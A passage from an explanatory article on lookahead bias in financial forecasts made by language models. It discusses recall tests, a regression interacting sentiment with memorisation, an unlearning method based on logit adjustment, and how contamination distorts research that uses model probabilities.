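Gao and colleagues therefore checked whether $P(\text{up})-P(\text{down})$ predicted actual returns. In the half of the data with higher LAP, an increase in this difference from 0 to 1 was associated with a return 0.31 percentage points higher. In the other half, there was no significant relationship. Before the cutoff, about 23% of the queries had a LAP of at least 0.95. In 2024, after the cutoff, none of the 7,806 queries had a LAP above 0.0001. This drop alone would not prove recall, because a model might learn to answer "unknown" for any recent date, but the drop and the link to actual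 returns together are good evidence of recall.

### Testing whether recall affects the forecast

A model may store an outcome without using it when it reads a headline. Gao and colleagues describe the forecast as

$$\hat\mu=\mu(X)+\gamma L\,\varepsilon$$

where $\mu(X)$ is the best prediction from the headline, $\varepsilon$ is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, $L$ is how much of the outcome the model has memorised and $\gamma$ is how much of that memory reaches the forecast. With LAP as the measure of $L$, they estimate the regression

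$$r=\text{company effect}+\text{date effect}+\varphi S+\eta\,\mathrm{LAP}+\delta\,(S\times\mathrm{LAP})+\text{error}$$

Here $r$ is the next day's return and $S$ is the model's rating of the headline (1 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad). A positive $\delta$ means the rating predicts returns better on days whose outcome the model seems to have learned in training.

The test detects partial recall more reliably than complete recall. In the formula for $\hat\mu$, the slope of the outcome on the forecast is 1 when $\gamma L=0$, rises above 1 with partial recall, and returns to 1 when $\gamma L=1$ because the forecast then equals the outcome. Gao and colleagues must therefore assume that the slope does not fall over the range of LAP in their data.

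The test covered stock returns and also companies' capital expenditure, which the model predicted from transcripts of calls with investors. The table gives the effects in percentage points per one-unit increase in the model's signal.

| | Stock returns | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| Observations before the cutoff | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Average effect of the signal | 0.21 | 0.547 |
| Interaction with LAP, $\delta$ | 0.162 (t = 3.64) | 0.512 (t = 2.01) |
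| Increase per standard deviation of LAP | 32% of the average effect | 12% of the average effect |
| Effect of the signal after the cutoff | 0.436 (t = 6.47) | 0.230 (t = 3.44) |

For stock returns, the estimated effect was 0.141 points at a LAP of 0 and 0.303 at a LAP of 1, so strong recall roughly doubled it. The signal also predicted outcomes from after the cutoff, and for stock returns it was stronger in 2024 than in the earlier years. The results therefore give no reason to dismiss the forecasts as mere recall.

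Market volatility could also explain the interaction. Average LAP for stock returns peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made share prices unusually volatile. News may move prices more in such a year, which would produce a positive $\delta$ even if the model recalled nothing. The date effects remove each day's average return but not a stronger response to news.

Gao and colleagues point out that the interaction was no longer significant after the cutoff (t = 1.06), but the later sample had only 7,568 headlines, about a twelfth as many as the earlier one. Since t-values grow with the square root of the sample size, an equally strong interaction would have had a t-value of about $3.64/\sqrt{12}=1.05$ in the later sample. The interaction may therefore have vanished, or the sample may have been too small to detect it. The recall queries are better evidence that the model had stored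 outcomes.

Other researchers try to remove the problem instead of measuring it. Gao and colleagues cite work with the date-limited models ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, which found modest lookahead bias in an earlier study of stock returns. The larger of the two has only 1.5 billion parameters. To avoid retraining a large model, Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, adjust its logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities:

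$$\hat\ell=\ell_{\text{large}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{retain}}-\ell_{\text{forget}})$$

The last two terms come from small models, a "retain" model fine-tuned on information to keep and a "forget" model fine-tuned on information to remove. If the forget model scores a token much higher than the retain model does, the adjustment makes the large model less likely to output that token.

The method significantly reduced the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3's recall of company takeovers, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. It can remove only what the small models have learned to distinguish, and Merchant and Levy warn that it becomes unstable if the models format their answers differently. Their test on airline shares removed information from 2014 to 2016 and kept newer reports, whereas a historical forecast requires the opposite.

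### Reversed, resized or unchanged

| Use of probabilities | Main control | Effect of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting reading times | Models trained without the passages | The trend remained; deliberate contamination exaggerated it |
| Detecting machine writing | Texts from after the cutoff; private essays | Probably reversed the verdict on a few famous texts; little sign of an effect on ordinary ones |
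| Measuring scientific surprise | Publication after the cutoff | Unknown for papers with earlier preprints; large differences are safer than weak correlations |
| Forecasting returns and investment | Recall queries; outcomes from after the cutoff | Probably enlarged the effect where recall was strong; the forecasts still worked after the cutoff |

The clearest reversals are in measurements of single texts. There are so many copies of the Constitution that memorisation can outweigh everything else in its score, and a measurement of one text includes no other documents to average out the error.

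Contamination is less able to reverse a relationship measured across thousands of words or papers. Lowering the surprisal of every word by the same amount would not change the correlation between surprisal and reading time, so contamination changes the result only if it affects some words, texts or models more than others. Larger models memorise more, so contamination steepened the reading-time trend across model sizes. A model recalls some trading days and not others, so the apparent skill of its forecasts can depend on which days it recalls. For scientific papers, the uneven effect probably comes from preprints, and the publication dates that Zhang and Evans used do not identify which papers had one.
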